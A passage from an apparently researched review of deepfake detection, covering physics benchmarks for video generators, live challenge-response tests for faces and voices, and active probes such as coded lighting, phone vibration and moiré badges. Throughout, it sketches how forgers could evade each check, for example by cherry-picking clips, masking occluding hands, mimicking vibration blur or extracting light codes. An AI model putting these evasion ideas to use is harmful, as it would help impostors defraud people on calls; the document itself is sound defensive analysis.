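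The second half is harder. A generator that repaints the scene may shift an edge or change the timing of a contact, and it must add whatever the simulator left out, such as splashes, dust and sound. The forger also needs a three-dimensional model of the scene with plausible weights and friction, which is easy to build for a ball on a ramp and difficult for a crowd. A simulator therefore helps the forger most in scenes with a few solid objects that software can track, which are also the scenes where physics-based checks work best.

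### Why a failed benchmark is not yet a detector

Despite the low scores, a verifier may not be able to apply the benchmark's measurements to suspicious videos, because Gao and colleagues chose the scenes and a forger would choose different ones. In the benchmark, a fixed camera films from the side, the ball leaves at 45 degrees, and the whole flight is in frame. A forger who has to show the ball can follow it with a moving camera or cut away before it lands.

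The benchmark's designers also know which law applies, whereas a verifier has to infer it from the video. For a throw at angle θ, the ratio of maximum height to range, H/R, is tan θ/4. A real ball thrown at 60 degrees has a ratio of 0.43, so a detector that required 0.25 would reject it. The verifier could measure the launch angle first, but air resistance also changes the ratio, as with a shuttlecock, which falls more steeply than it rises.

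These measurements also provide no false-alarm rate. The October benchmark scored generated clips and clean animations, but no genuine footage. A compressed phone video of a real falling ball, shot slightly off-axis by an unsteady hand, might also score far below 100. Physics-IQ includes real recordings, but it uses them as the reference for generated clips of the same experiments, and a verifier who had such a recording would not need the check.

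Many low scores also come from failures that no forger would publish. Benchmarks measure the average clip, but a verifier receives the one the forger chose. In the hardest group of experiments in the Last Exam, only 56.9% of clips passed the steadiness test, so in many clips the required event never clearly happened. A forger would see this and try again. In VideoPhy-2, about a third of Wan 2.1's clips satisfied the judges, so a forger would need about three attempts to get one that did. The six generators that Rädsch and colleagues tested cost between $0.10 and $0.80 a clip.

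### Generators that respond in real time

The generators in the October benchmark all make a fixed-length clip from a fixed prompt, and the forger can take as long as necessary to choose among the results. A forger on a live call needs a generator that reacts while it runs. Interactive world models do this by producing each new piece of video from the preceding frames and the user's latest action.

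Interactive video generators reached real-time speed before they could keep a scene consistent. In 2024, Google researchers showed GameNGen, a network that played the game Doom at over 20 frames a second on a single specialised chip. Each new frame depended on only about three seconds of history, so the network could fail to preserve what lay behind the player. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, generated scenes from a text description at 24 frames a second and stayed largely consistent for a few minutes. Its memory of details reached back about one minute. Users could type instructions to change the weather or add an object during the session, and a verifier's physical challenge would require this kind of reaction. Researchers were still working on memory a year later, when Qian and colleagues published Matrix-Game 3.5, a real-time world model with a new form of memory.

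Other systems replace or redraw a person together with the surroundings. Live Avatar, released by a group at Alibaba in December 2025, animates a person from speech at 20 frames a second. It uses a model with 14 billion parameters and needs five data-centre graphics processors, whereas the face swapper of Luo and colleagues reaches the same rate on one consumer card. Both systems can run for at least ten minutes. MirageLSD, which Decart presented in July 2025, redraws the entire picture from a live camera. Decart reported a rate of 24 frames a second and a response time under 40 milliseconds.

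Live Avatar's frame rate is a poor guide to its rendering delay, because five processors can work on different stages of successive frames at once. They can deliver a frame every 50 milliseconds even though each frame takes much longer to make. In Kably's simulation of eye responses, a 50-millisecond delay was easy to detect after three rounds and a 25-millisecond delay after ten. By that standard, even Decart's reported delay would be detectable with a good camera on site, but over an ordinary video call the connection's varying delay could hide it.

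No benchmark here measured whether these fast systems obey physics as well as the slow ones. There is some reason to expect them to do worse, since the Cosmos generators in *World Models Need a Physical Registry* refined each clip in 35 or 50 steps, while Live Avatar uses four. A live generator also has to draw the first frame of a reaction without information about what the verifier will do next, and it can't discard a bad take. But when an impostor moves in front of the camera, the real movement already obeys physical laws, and the software only has to preserve it. The harder case is when the verifier chooses a scene with an event that the impostor's surroundings do not supply, such as a particular light falling on the target's face.

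## Live experiments in which the person must perform an action

The simplest way to probe a live caller is to ask for an action that face-swap software draws badly. Fortune (2025) reports that Dawid Moczadło, co-founder of a data security software company, tried this on a job candidate whose face blurred at the edges when he moved. The candidate ignored Moczadło's request to hold a hand in front of his face. An honest applicant might also refuse, out of embarrassment or annoyance. But a refusal and a blurry face together are more suspicious than a blurry face alone, which a poor connection can cause.

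By 2022, experts were recommending that people ask callers to press a finger into the side of the nose or turn in full profile (Fortune, 2022). Few people notice a face swap without such a request. In his 2025 bachelor's thesis, *Real-time generovanie video deepfakes*, Novosád tested 45 people in live video calls. Of the 30 whose caller wore a swapped face, 8 noticed, and none of the other 15 suspected anything.

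### From request to verdict

*DF-Captcha* (2022), an early proposal for screening calls, describes a program that sends a recorded request, cuts the response out of the call and searches only that short segment for anomalies. The user then decides whether to continue the call or ask for another challenge. Later systems follow the same plan. Drtil, in *Detection of Facial Deepfakes Using Interactive Liveness Tests*, gives concrete rules for an early version of the system that Firc and colleagues later tested:

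1. The program draws an action at random, such as turning the head or covering part of the face.
2. The caller has ten seconds to perform it.
3. The program checks the action by tracking 468 points on the face and 21 on the hand. A head turn has to exceed 30 degrees, and a hand has to cover at least 30% of the box around the face.
4. Detectors score every frame for traces of synthesis. The program keeps the highest scores from each action and gives more weight to demanding actions, such as a hand over the face, than to small changes of expression.

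The first three steps defeat most recordings but not a live face swap, which copies the impostor's movements. Firc and colleagues cite attacks on commercial services that succeeded for this reason. The verifier therefore also needs the fourth step.

The fourth step also depends on the third, because the picture stays clean if an impostor ignores the request or the software fails to draw the action. For example, a generator may erase a pair of sunglasses and show an undamaged face. A detector that looks only for damage would pass this clip, but a program that looks for sunglasses would reject it.

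### Gotcha and the tools of 2022

The *Gotcha* study was the first to test many such actions on faces. Mittal and colleagues recorded 47 people without a challenge and then performing up to eight challenges each, including moving the head, covering the face with a hand or a mask, pressing on the skin and sticking out the tongue. Three generators then used nearly every participant as a target for the other 46. The resulting dataset has 56,247 videos, of which 409 are genuine. The generators worked on finished recordings, so the study measured how well they handled difficult input, but not under the time pressure of a call.

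Forty-three people who had passed a short test judged a sample of 150 clips, in which the impostor and the target matched in sex, complexion and facial structure. They rated how fake each clip looked and noted whether the person had performed the action. A clip without the action received the worst possible score. The ratings separated fakes from genuine clips with an AUC of 0.886.

That figure appears to pool clips with and without a challenge, so it doesn't show how much the challenges added. The change in degradation scores is more informative. A challenge raised the score by 25% for fakes from *DeepFaceLab*, the generator whose fakes looked best, but also by 12% for genuine videos. Real people also look odd when they press a finger into their cheek. A flashing light confused the judges most, and they mistook some genuine clips for fakes and some fakes for genuine clips.

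Software did worse than people at detecting the fakes. Two established detectors performed poorly on the challenge videos, and Mittal and colleagues suggest that the challenges caused kinds of damage absent from the detectors' training data. A network they trained on part of their own data reached an AUC of 0.732. It also scored how much worse each fake was than a genuine video of the same target. Averaged over the three generators, this gap was 12.7% without a challenge, 15.1% with a hand over the face, 19.1% with head movement and 30.5% with a surgical mask. With sunglasses it was 11.9%, lower than with no challenge, partly because some generators left the sunglasses out.

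Part of the weakness came from a shortage of pictures of the target. Mittal and colleagues trained four copies of a face-swapping model on video of one person, each with a single direction of head turn, and a fifth copy on all four directions. Each of the first four worked well only near its own direction, while the fifth worked in all of them. A head turn is therefore a better test when the caller claims to be someone who faces the camera in all their public photos than when the caller claims to be a film star, whose profile is easy to find.

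Mittal and colleagues also tested an impostor with plenty of footage. A version of *DeepFaceLab* with more varied training data and its own module for separating the face from objects in front of it took about three weeks to train. It handled several of the challenges well, especially those that covered the face. The researchers then combined four challenges in sequence, and the degradation scores from both people and software rose to nearly 90%, far above their 37% threshold for classifying a clip as fake. But the published curve covers only the fakes. Genuine people also look stranger with each odd request, so the verifier would need their scores over the same four challenges to know how many honest callers the sequence would reject.

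These results are dated because the study left out diffusion models, which were then too slow for live use. Its ratings of people's willingness to cooperate may stay relevant longer. Twenty-five participants rated how willing they would be to perform each action to verify themselves in an online meeting, and the actions that exposed fakes best were only moderately acceptable to them.

### Tasks for a voice on the phone

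A verifier on a phone call has no face to examine but can test the limits of voice-conversion software. This software turns an impostor's speech into the target's voice, and it is trained mostly on calm, ordinary talking. Yasur, Frankovits and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake CAPTCHA*, built a system called D-CAPTCHA around these limits. The caller first gives a name, then hears an instruction such as "at the tone, knock three times while introducing yourself". The response must start within about a second, sound realistic, include the requested task and match the voice that gave the name.

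The voice check stops an impostor from switching off the converter during the few seconds of the task. It works less well for humming and coughing, which reveal little about who is speaking. Tasks that the caller performs while talking are harder to evade this way.

Yasur and colleagues recorded 20 volunteers performing nine tasks and ran the recordings through StarGANv2-VC, the voice converter that 41 listeners had found the most convincing of five. They set each of the three automatic checks to reject about 1% of genuine responses. Together, the checks caught between 89% and 100% of the fakes, depending on the task, with an accuracy of 91% to 100%. On ordinary speech, the best detector caught 66% of the fakes at the same false-alarm rate, with an accuracy of 71%.

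The realism detectors contributed less to this gain than might be expected. These are the AUCs of the five that Yasur and colleagues tried:

| Detector | Ordinary speech | Talking and clapping | Coughing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecRNet | 0.952 | 0.538 | 0.789 |
| GMM-ASVspoof | 0.949 | 0.978 | 0.833 |
| One-Class | 0.939 | 0.967 | 0.832 |
| Local Outlier Factor | 0.678 | 0.930 | 0.982 |
| PC-DARTS | 0.551 | 0.557 | 0.635 |

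SpecRNet, the best detector on ordinary speech, became almost useless when people clapped. The next two detectors improved slightly with clapping and got worse with coughing. Much of the system's gain therefore probably came from the task check, which rejects a response if the converter has lost the clap or the tune. An impostor's actions are easier to reproduce in video because a face swapper leaves most of the picture untouched, while a voice converter processes the entire sound and can destroy the action.

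Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues (2024), in *PITCH*, extended the idea to 20 tasks and 100 speakers. They collected 18,600 genuine recordings and used FreeVC, a newer converter that can copy a voice from one short sample, to make 1.6 million fakes. Each response x to a task receives a degradation score:

M(x) = [(1 − C) + W + (1 − R/5)] / 3

C is 1 if a program recognises the task in the response and 0 if it doesn't, W is the share of words lost, and R is a predicted naturalness rating out of 5. Suppose the task is to whisper. A fake that comes out as normal speech (C = 0), loses 30% of the words and is rated 3.5 for naturalness gets a score of (1 + 0.3 + 0.3)/3 = 0.53. A genuine whisper (C = 1) that loses 10% of the words and is rated 3 gets (0 + 0.1 + 0.4)/3 = 0.17. With the threshold at 0.25, the system flags the first and accepts the second.

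A response without the task always scores at least 0.33, so the system also flags honest callers who perform the task badly, which could happen often. Human checkers found the requested task missing from about one in seven genuine recordings, and most people who tried to speak while holding their nose did not do it recognisably.

Ten of the 20 tasks had an AUC above 0.70, averaging 0.887. The best were speaking over instrumental music (0.98), cupping a hand over the mouth (0.97) and reading foreign words (0.97), while clapping (0.51) and coughing or whistling (0.54) were close to chance. The AUC for ordinary speech was 0.56, partly because two thirds of the formula measures the loss of a task or of words, and ordinary speech involves no task. Trained detectors can do much better on ordinary speech, as three in the table above did, so the rise from 0.56 to 0.887 overstates what a verifier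 would gain by adding a challenge to a good detector.

The tasks helped people too. On a difficult sample, listeners classified 52.2% of ordinary clips correctly, about the same as guessing, but 84.9% of clips with a cupped mouth and 89.2% of those with instrumental music. Their average over ordinary speech and the ten best tasks was 72.6%. A second group judged each clip alone, then saw the software's verdict and could change their answers, and their average rose to 79.4%. Listeners switched to the right answer 45.4% of the time when only the software was right, and to the wrong answer 29.8% of the time when only they were right.

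Letting the software overrule less confident listeners raised accuracy to 84.5%. Mittal and colleagues present this as a benefit of combining people and machines, but the software alone was more accurate, at 87.7%. A bank may still prefer to keep a person in charge to avoid having a program hang up on its customers.

### Attacks on the voice tasks

About a year after Yasur and colleagues published D-CAPTCHA's nine tasks, Mittal and colleagues reported that FreeVC had made six of them ineffective. The two studies scored the responses differently, which may explain some of the apparent decline. But several of the failed tasks, such as changing one's speed or volume, stay close to normal speech, and a better converter should be able to handle them.

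An attacker can also target the software that checks the response. Nguyen-Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *D-CAPTCHA++*, rebuilt the system and altered converted speech in ways too faint to hear, which fooled the realism detector about 32% of the time and the task check about 31%. Retraining both on altered examples cut these rates to 2.3% and 0.6%. The retraining protects against the kind of alteration the researchers tried, but a different kind may require further retraining.

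Mittal and colleagues argue that some audio challenge will always defeat the converters, because generative models don't simulate physics or the human vocal tract. Their own results give reason to doubt this, since they attribute the converters' trouble with high-pitched speech to a shortage of high-pitched voices in the training data, which a developer can fix by collecting more. A converter doesn't need to simulate the vocal tract if it has learned from enough examples what whispering sounds like.

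### The Brno experiment

Firc and colleagues at Brno University of Technology tested live face swaps. Six volunteers each did 18 webcam sessions, six as themselves and twelve with another person's face. The researchers used two free face-swap programs, *DeepFaceLive* and *FaceFusion*, for 36 sessions each, and a virtual camera passed the result to the verification system. They matched the 24 target identities to the volunteers by gender and ethnic group. In each session, the volunteer held still for two seconds and then performed five to nine random actions.

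The main comparison used UCF, a passive detector whose developers had not trained it on either program and which Firc and colleagues left unchanged. Its scores separated attacks from genuine sessions with an AUC of 0.878 while people held still. Averaged over the active gestures, its scores had an AUC of 0.988, an improvement of 0.110 (95% interval 0.032 to 0.161). Leaving out any one of the six volunteers kept the AUC for the active gestures between 0.983 and 0.998, so no single person accounts for the result.

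Not every action helped. The next table gives the AUC for single windows of each kind of action:

| Action | DeepFaceLive | FaceFusion |
|---|---|---|
| Holding still | 0.847 | 0.910 |
| Changing expression | 0.871 | 0.924 |
| Turning or leaning the head | 0.927 | 0.943 |
| Covering part of the face | 0.882 | 0.840 |
| Two demands at once | 0.932 | 0.867 |

Head movements have the highest scores across both programs, but with six volunteers even these gains are compatible with no effect. Covering the face against *FaceFusion* lowered the AUC from 0.910 to 0.840, the only change whose interval (−0.180 to −0.017) excludes zero. Firc and colleagues treat even this result as exploratory, because they made eight such comparisons and one could stand out by chance.

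### What the actions add to a passive detector

The same passive detector, UCF, produced both the 0.878 and the 0.988, so most of the gain comes from the footage it was given. A turned head or a combined gesture makes the swapping software produce flaws that UCF can already detect. The method therefore still depends on passive inspection. If a future swapper leaves no detectable trace during any of the actions, requesting one at random will show only that the caller isn't a recording.

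The comparison also gives the active part an advantage unrelated to gestures, because the still segment lasts two seconds and the active part contains at least five separate windows. Averaging four independent windows halves the spread of the scores without changing the distance between the average scores of genuine callers and impostors. If the scores are normally distributed, this alone would raise an AUC of 0.878 to about 0.99.

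Real windows from one call are not independent, and four still shots of the same face would probably repeat the same errors. Gestures may help mostly by making the windows differ. Adding a condition in which people hold still for the same length of time would show how much of the gain requires a challenge. This matters to a bank because asking a customer to sit still for 20 seconds is less awkward than asking for five gestures.

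The complete system combined the detectors with a requirement to finish every action in time. It missed 2.8% of attacks and rejected 11.1% of genuine sessions. There were only 36 genuine sessions, so the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 25%, and the range would be wider if it accounted for the same six people being tested repeatedly.

Two design choices may have contributed to the false alarms. Firc and colleagues set the thresholds using recordings of only one person, and they made the system permanently reject a session after a single high-confidence sign of synthesis, although it analyses about 15 frames a second. Under this rule, each additional challenge makes the system more likely to catch an impostor but also more likely to reject an honest caller. Averaging the scores, as in the experiment's main comparison, avoids that problem.

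### Response time as evidence

The Brno experiment also measured how long people took to pass the program's check of each action. The median was 3.1 seconds in genuine sessions, 3.6 with *FaceFusion* and 4.0 with *DeepFaceLive*. All six volunteers were slower on average with a swapped face, by 0.2 to 1.6 seconds.

A verifier can't make that personal comparison with a stranger, because the verifier doesn't know how quickly the caller normally reacts. Response time alone separated attacks from genuine sessions with an AUC of 0.732 when averaged over a session, and 0.653 for a single action. It is thus much weaker evidence than the detector's scores, though the two could complement each other.

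The extra time is much longer than the 25 to 50 millisecond delays that were detectable in Kably's simulation of eye movements, but the measurement is also much coarser. It starts when the previous action ends, so it includes the time needed for the person to understand the request and move, for the software to render the result, and for the checking program to recognise it. Recognition may account for some of the extra time, because a distorted hand or face is harder for the program to accept. Response time was most informative for actions that covered the face, with an AUC of 0.800, which fits this explanation.

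All sessions ran on one server, without the varying delays of an ordinary video call. Firc and colleagues also discarded sessions that timed out and did not record their number or length, so the gap could be larger or smaller than the one they measured. They recommend that anyone who uses response time calibrate it for their own system.

### How long covering the face stayed useful

Asking someone to cover part of their face is one of the best-known challenges. IBTimes UK's *What Is The Three-Finger Test?* describes a clip that spread on social media, in which a scammer's face swap failed when the other person asked them to hold three fingers in front of their face. The challenge is easy to explain and the failure is easy to see, but a defence existed before the research that recommends the challenge. *DeepFaceLab* (2020), which introduced the program of the same name, describes XSeg, a tool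 that lets users train a mask to separate the face from objects such as fingers, hair or glasses.

In *Gotcha*, the standard version of *DeepFaceLab* had no mask for objects in front of the face, so they blended into it or vanished. The version with a mask handled them much better, but required three weeks of training and plenty of footage of the target. By 2026, *FaceFusion* had an optional ready-made mask, and Firc and colleagues needed only four photos of each target. The basic countermeasure was not new, but impostors now needed much less skill and time to pass the test.

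This suggests that the challenge has lost value, but the evidence is limited. Firc and colleagues always ran *FaceFusion* with the mask switched on, so their results don't show whether the mask caused the drop from 0.910 to 0.840. The 2022 and 2026 results also use different scores, so they can't be compared directly. A hand over the face was already one of the weaker challenges by the automatic score in *Gotcha*.

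Detection showed no such drop against *DeepFaceLive*, the other program in the Brno experiment, where covering the face gave an AUC of 0.882, compared with 0.847 for holding still. A challenge can therefore stop helping against one tool while still working against another, and a verifier usually doesn't know which tool a caller is using. An impostor who expects to be asked to put a hand over their face will choose a program that handles it. Drawing requests at random from several categories makes that choice harder, and retesting each category when new programs appear shows which requests to retire.

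Even against *FaceFusion*, asking people to cover their faces was still useful. It made the detector's task harder, but impostors also took longer to pass the check. A verifier could keep this request to measure how long people take, and rely on head turns to judge the image.

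## Experiments in which the verifier changes the physical scene

The verifier can challenge a caller without asking them to do anything, by changing the light in the room or shaking the camera and then checking whether the picture changes as a genuine one would. In all the methods in this section, the verifier adds a known signal to the scene, predicts how it would appear in video of real surfaces shot with a real camera, and measures how well the video matches that prediction.

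The signal a verifier adds to the scene can be too faint for people to notice, because the verifier knows what to look for. Some probes run during a call. Others are built into a lamp or a badge so that someone can check a recording afterwards, even one made with a stranger's camera.

### Screen light on the caller's face

A verifier can usually light a video caller's face by controlling the caller's computer display. Gerstner and Farid (2022), in *Detecting Real-Time Deep-Fake Videos Using Active Illumination*, used the display to change the face's appearance and measured in real time how far it departed from the expected change. Michael, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-Coded Illumination*, describe the signal as a solid area of the screen whose hue varies over time. If the area turns from blue to red, a real cheek should become slightly redder. The caller needs no special equipment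 and only has to face the screen.

Guo, Wang and Lyu, in *Detection of Real-Time Deepfakes in Video Conferencing with Active Probing*, object that ambient light, the layout of the room and make-up can all disturb such a subtle measurement. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of ambient light in *Turn Your Face Into An Attack Surface*, where they studied the reflections as a way to spy on callers. Their software tried to recognise which application a person was using from the screen light on their face. It was right at least 96% of the time in ordinary indoor light, measured at 36 to 131 lux on the face, but less than 30% of the time above 300 lux. A probe that turns the whole screen red is easier to detect than the difference between two applications, so it should tolerate more light, but an honest caller beside a sunny window could still fail the check.

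Choi (2024), in *Building Secure and Engaging Video Communication by Using Monitor Illumination*, proposes a version that compares the face with whatever the monitor is showing, so it doesn't need a special signal. A new employee would watch set videos for about 30 minutes in front of a webcam, and the recording would be used to train a model of how that person's face reflects the screen. This takes more cooperation than a colour test and can't be used on strangers.

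Gerstner and Farid mention no test against an adaptive attacker in their abstract. The screen also lights the impostor's own face, so face-swapping software only has to carry the colour change over to the target's face, and common tools already adjust the skin colour to match the forehead and neck. Guo and colleagues thought that the swappers of the time could not follow such subtle changes. A developer could fix this by copying the change in average colour from each webcam frame. A fully synthetic caller has no lit face to copy, but its software could read the colours from the screen and tint the face to match.

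### A pattern in the eye

The front of the eye acts as a small convex mirror, so it can reflect a shape as well as a colour. In the test by Guo and colleagues, the host of a call briefly shows a simple shape on the shared screen, such as a diamond on a white background. A program finds the caller's eyes, isolates each iris and converts the reflection to black and white. It then compares the reflection with copies of the shape at several sizes and flags the caller if the best match is poor.

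They recorded two people on Zoom, each about 30 cm from a laptop, and made fakes from the recordings with DeepFaceLive and a similar program, Avatarify. The shapes were visible in the real eyes, but the fake eyes had almost no correlation with them. The paper gives no error rates, and two people would be too few to estimate any.

The reflection is very small. Guo and colleagues calculate that a shape 14.5 cm high would cover about 16 by 16 pixels in a 720-line picture. This is optimistic, because they use the radius of the whole eyeball (about 1.25 cm) instead of the cornea (about 0.78 cm) and omit a factor of two from the formula for a convex mirror. A mirror of radius R makes an object of height h at distance d appear about hR/2d high, which here gives 0.19 cm, or about 5 pixels across. The size in pixels also falls with the square of the distance. At 63.5 cm, the viewing distance that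 Huang and colleagues cite as medical advice, the shape would be only about one pixel across. The caller would have to lean in close or use a much better camera.

A random shape can't be known in advance, but it appears on the impostor's own screen as soon as the host displays it. Software could capture it there, shrink it and paste a curved copy into each eye. Guo and colleagues did not test this attack. They suggest more complex patterns, such as text giving the date and time of the meeting, but text would be illegible at 16 pixels across, let alone 5. Better cameras would allow more complex patterns, and a generator would then have to place them correctly as the eyes and head moved.

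### Shaking the caller's phone

Xie and Luo (2024), in *Shaking the Fake*, use a phone's vibration motor as the probe. Their system, SFake, has the calling application switch the motor on and off in a random pattern. The vibration slightly blurs the picture, and SFake checks whether the face becomes blurred and sharp in the same rhythm. The steps are:

1. The application focuses the camera on the face, zooms in to twice the normal size and picks a vibration pattern. The pattern has a period, such as one second, and a duty cycle, the share of each period during which the motor runs (20%, 50% or 80%).
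2. The program selects small areas with strong edges, such as the outline of the nose, and avoids the eyes and eyebrows because they move.
3. It measures the sharpness of these areas in each of the 120 frames of a four-second clip.
4. It keeps only the frequencies that the chosen pattern should produce, and a small neural network judges the remaining signal.

Xie and Luo recorded 15 people with eight phone models from five manufacturers and ran the recordings through five face swappers. They trained the network on fakes from only one swapper, DeepFaceLive. Accuracy ranged from 95.2% to 98.8% across the five swappers, and SFake beat all six existing detectors in the comparison on four of them. Processing a four-second clip took 4.52 seconds.

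The test was easier than a real call. Xie and Luo cut ten overlapping four-second clips from each 20-second recording and chose the training clips at random, so some test clips probably shared frames with training clips. The phone also stood in a holder 20 cm from the face. When people held it by hand, accuracy fell to 58%, but it recovered to 92% once the program tracked the face.

SFake also needs video with at least 1,080 lines, since lower-resolution video loses the faint blur. Huang and colleagues measured 360 to 720 lines over a 25-minute Zoom call. Xie and Luo suggest running the check on the caller's phone, before the network reduces the video quality. But an impostor controls that phone and could tamper with the program.

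Xie and Luo attribute the blur to a loss of focus, but their calculation uses a focal length of 26 mm. Manufacturers quote this figure for comparison with larger cameras, and a phone is too thin to hold such a lens. With a real phone lens, the 1.5-micrometre vibration they estimate would cause far less defocus than they calculate. The blur probably comes from the camera shaking or tilting. The recordings do show the blur, so the probe can work whatever the cause.

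A forger wouldn't need to model the cause either. Xie and Luo imitated vibration in one of their experiments by applying a light Gaussian blur. A forger's software could apply the same blur to the finished picture each time the application switched on the motor. Randomising the pattern wouldn't prevent this, because the phone has to receive the command. Xie and Luo did not test such an attacker.

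### Codes hidden in a room's lights

A speaker at a public event can't control the cameras in the audience but may be able to control the lights. Michael and colleagues vary the brightness of a lamp slightly according to a secret random code. Every camera in the room then records the code, whoever owns it. For one pixel, the brightness at time t is

y(t) = (l + c(t)) × r + n(t)

Here l is the lamp's steady brightness, c(t) is the code, n(t) is noise, and r measures how much of the lamp's light reaches the camera from that point in the scene. To recover r, the analyst multiplies each frame's brightness by the code value for that frame, sums the products, and divides by the sum of the squared code values.

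Suppose l is 100, r is 0.5 and the code is +2, −2, −2, +2. Without noise, the pixel's brightness in the four frames is 51, 49, 49 and 51. Multiplying each brightness by its code value and adding the results gives 102 − 98 − 98 + 102 = 8. The squared code values add up to 16, and 8/16 = 0.5, which is r. A steady ceiling light raises all four frames equally, so it cancels out. If a forger pastes in an object with a constant brightness of 50, the sum is 100 − 100 − 100 + 100 = 0, and the object comes out black. Noise requires a longer code, and most of the experiments used 450 frames, or 15 seconds at 30 frames a second.

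Repeating the calculation for every pixel gives a code image, which shows the scene as if only the coded lamp were on. A second lamp can have its own code, such as +2, +2, −2, −2. Multiplying the two codes frame by frame and adding the products gives zero, so the analyst can recover a separate image for each lamp.

The code also shows when the camera recorded each frame. In one test, Michael and colleagues edited an interview so that the subject seemed to support fake political videos. The code showed that the answers came from a sound check recorded before the interviewer asked the questions. The same method can reveal a missing word or slowed-down footage, even if no unedited recording survives.

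The code can come from cheap equipment, such as an ordinary, unmodified monitor or an adapted LED lamp that cost less than $50. The codes vary between 2 and 9 times a second, which is slow enough for ordinary video to capture and faster than the changes likely to trigger a camera's automatic exposure. At one public event, an audience of over 100 people did not notice the flicker. The method works less well on dark surfaces, in scenes with constant movement and in bright sunlight, although it could still recover the code outdoors from shaded areas.

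### Why a forger has to fake the scene twice

In a conference room test, Michael and colleagues edited a stuffed toy into video of a table lit by a coded lamp and a coded monitor. The toy looked plausible in the ordinary frame but didn't reflect either code. In the lamp's code image, a real person's head cast a shadow but the toy did not. The head's shadow was barely visible in the ordinary video because a ceiling light filled it in.

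A more careful forger would have to draw the toy twice, once as lit by the lamp alone and once as lit by the monitor alone, with the right shadow each time. The forger would then have to make each version flicker with its own code and add both to the steady light. This requires knowing the codes, which averaging the pixels in genuine footage may reveal. If random noise changes each pixel by about two brightness levels, the average of a million pixels varies by only about 0.002 levels, far less than a flicker of half a level. Movement and compression make the codes harder to recover, and with two coded lights the average shows only the sum of their codes.

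Michael and colleagues tested several attacks by forgers who knew the method. Attempts to estimate or imitate the coded light tended to leave visible errors, because a slightly wrong code leaves remnants of the original scene or makes the new content inconsistent with its surroundings. Edits that only changed how much light a surface reflects were especially hard to detect, because the flicker changes in proportion. Multiplying the pixel in the example by 0.4 gives r = 0.2, just as a darker surface would. Letters on a flat sign differ from their background in reflectance, so a forger might be able to change them this way. Michael and colleagues mention a doctored sign in a campaign video as an example of real disinformation.

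A generator that can relight a scene makes the second picture easier to fake. A forger who has the codes can extract the code images with the analyst's formula, so the generator would only have to light the new content. Most of the protection would then come from keeping the codes secret. Secrecy protects best against a fake video of a meeting that never happened, because a forger without footage from that room and time has nothing to extract the code from.

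### Stripes that move with the camera

*Moiré Video Authentication* (Qing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) replaces the lamp with a badge that needs no power. Moiré fringes are the broad bands that appear when two fine patterns of lines overlap, as when a person looks through two layers of fence. The badge has a sheet of tiny cylindrical lenses, 0.508 mm apart, over printed lines 0.52 mm apart. The slight difference in spacing produces bands about 22 mm wide.

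The gap between the layers makes the bands slide across the badge when the camera moves sideways. If the gap is g, the printed spacing is p, and the camera is a distance D away and moves by Δx, the bands shift by an angle (their phase) of about

Δφ = 2πg × Δx / (pD)

With a gap of 1 mm and the camera one metre away, a 10 cm movement shifts the bands by about a fifth of a cycle, or 4 mm. The badge itself moves in the picture by fΔx/D, where f is the camera's focal length. Both movements are proportional to Δx/D, so their ratio, 2πg/(pf), is constant for a given badge and camera. A verifier can therefore check whether the bands and the badge move in this ratio without knowing the distance. Turning the camera moves the badge in the picture but not the bands, so the program uses four printed markers to estimate the turn and remove its effect.

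Qing and colleagues recorded 87 videos of 12 people in 29 scenes. They measured the correlation between the two movements, ignoring its sign, so 1 means exactly proportional and 0 means unrelated. The genuine videos averaged 0.87. To make the fakes, they gave a real first frame to Veo 3.1, Grok Imagine and LTX-2 and generated 321 clips. They discarded 229 with obvious faults, such as a badge that disappeared, and the other 92 averaged 0.57.

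The groups differ clearly but overlap. The genuine scores had a standard deviation of 0.14 and the fakes 0.21. If both were roughly normal, the AUC would be about 0.88, which is too low to settle whether a single video is authentic. The fakes' average is high partly because the program calculates correlations over 30 frames, and in such a short time any two steady movements are nearly proportional.

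The test ignores the size of the ratio, so bands that always move twice as fast as they should would still score close to 1. A forger therefore doesn't need a generator that reproduces the optics, because an ordinary program could track the badge in a fake video and draw bands that move in proportion to it. Badges that Qing and colleagues rendered with a standard graphics program averaged 0.99, but the researchers did not test a fake that combined such a badge with a generated person. A forger could also generate many clips and keep the best. On the same rough assumption, about one in 13 of the clips without obvious faults would reach 0.87, the average for genuine clips.

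The badge also does not verify the rest of the picture, and Qing and colleagues acknowledge that a face swap passes if it leaves the badge unchanged. For live calls, they suggest asking the caller to wave the badge in front of their face, so that the swapper has to handle both at once. They also suggest giving each person a badge with its own line pattern, which would reveal that the badge in the video belongs to someone else.

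### A message that only cameras see

Flicker slow enough for a phone camera to record would normally annoy people in the room. *Towards Imperceptible Watermarking Via Environment Illumination for Consumer Cameras* (Kawachi, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) describes a light that avoids this by switching between two mixtures of coloured LEDs that look like the same white. Camera sensors respond to colour slightly differently from eyes, so the picture changes by about one or two brightness levels out of 256. A change of mixture between time steps stands for 1, and no change stands for 0. The light sends 15 bits a second, enough for a 128-bit message, such as a time and place, in a ten-second clip.

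Fifteen people looking for flicker in a lightbox reported it in 9.3% of trials with the alternating light and 2.7% with a steady light. When the light changed in brightness instead, with the same signal strength for the camera, they noticed it 98.7% of the time. Two phones and a Nikon camera each received 6,400 bits without an error. The tests mostly used still objects, and Kawachi and colleagues left scenes with large changes in light or movement for later work.

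The method needs a special lamp with ten kinds of LED but no cooperation from the person filming. Kawachi and colleagues did not test it against a forger, and the message they describe has no secret key. Because the decoder averages the change over the whole picture, a forger could add the message to any video by tinting alternate frames very slightly, without relighting anything. For the same reason, someone could replace a face in a genuine recording and the message would probably stay readable.

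A cryptographic tag would stop forgers from inventing a time and place, since only someone with the key could compute a valid tag. A short tag would fit in the 128 bits, but anyone who could check it could also forge it. A common kind of digital signature, which the public can check but not forge, has 512 bits and would take 34 seconds to send. With either one, a forger could still copy the message from genuine footage of the same moment.

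### Secrets and difficult physics

The methods depend on different obstacles for the forger:

| Method | Equipment | Cooperation needed | What protects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen colour | Ordinary screen and webcam | Caller faces the screen | Colours unknown in advance |
| Corneal reflection | Ordinary screen, sharp camera | Caller sits very close | Shape unknown in advance |
| SFake | Phone with 1,080-line video and zoom | Caller keeps still for four seconds and lets the application control the phone | Vibration pattern unknown in advance |
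| Noise-coded light | Screen or modified lamp | Owner of the venue | Secret code, and a second view of the scene |
| Moiré badge | Lens sheet and printed lines | Person wears the badge, and badge or camera moves | Difficulty of drawing the bands |
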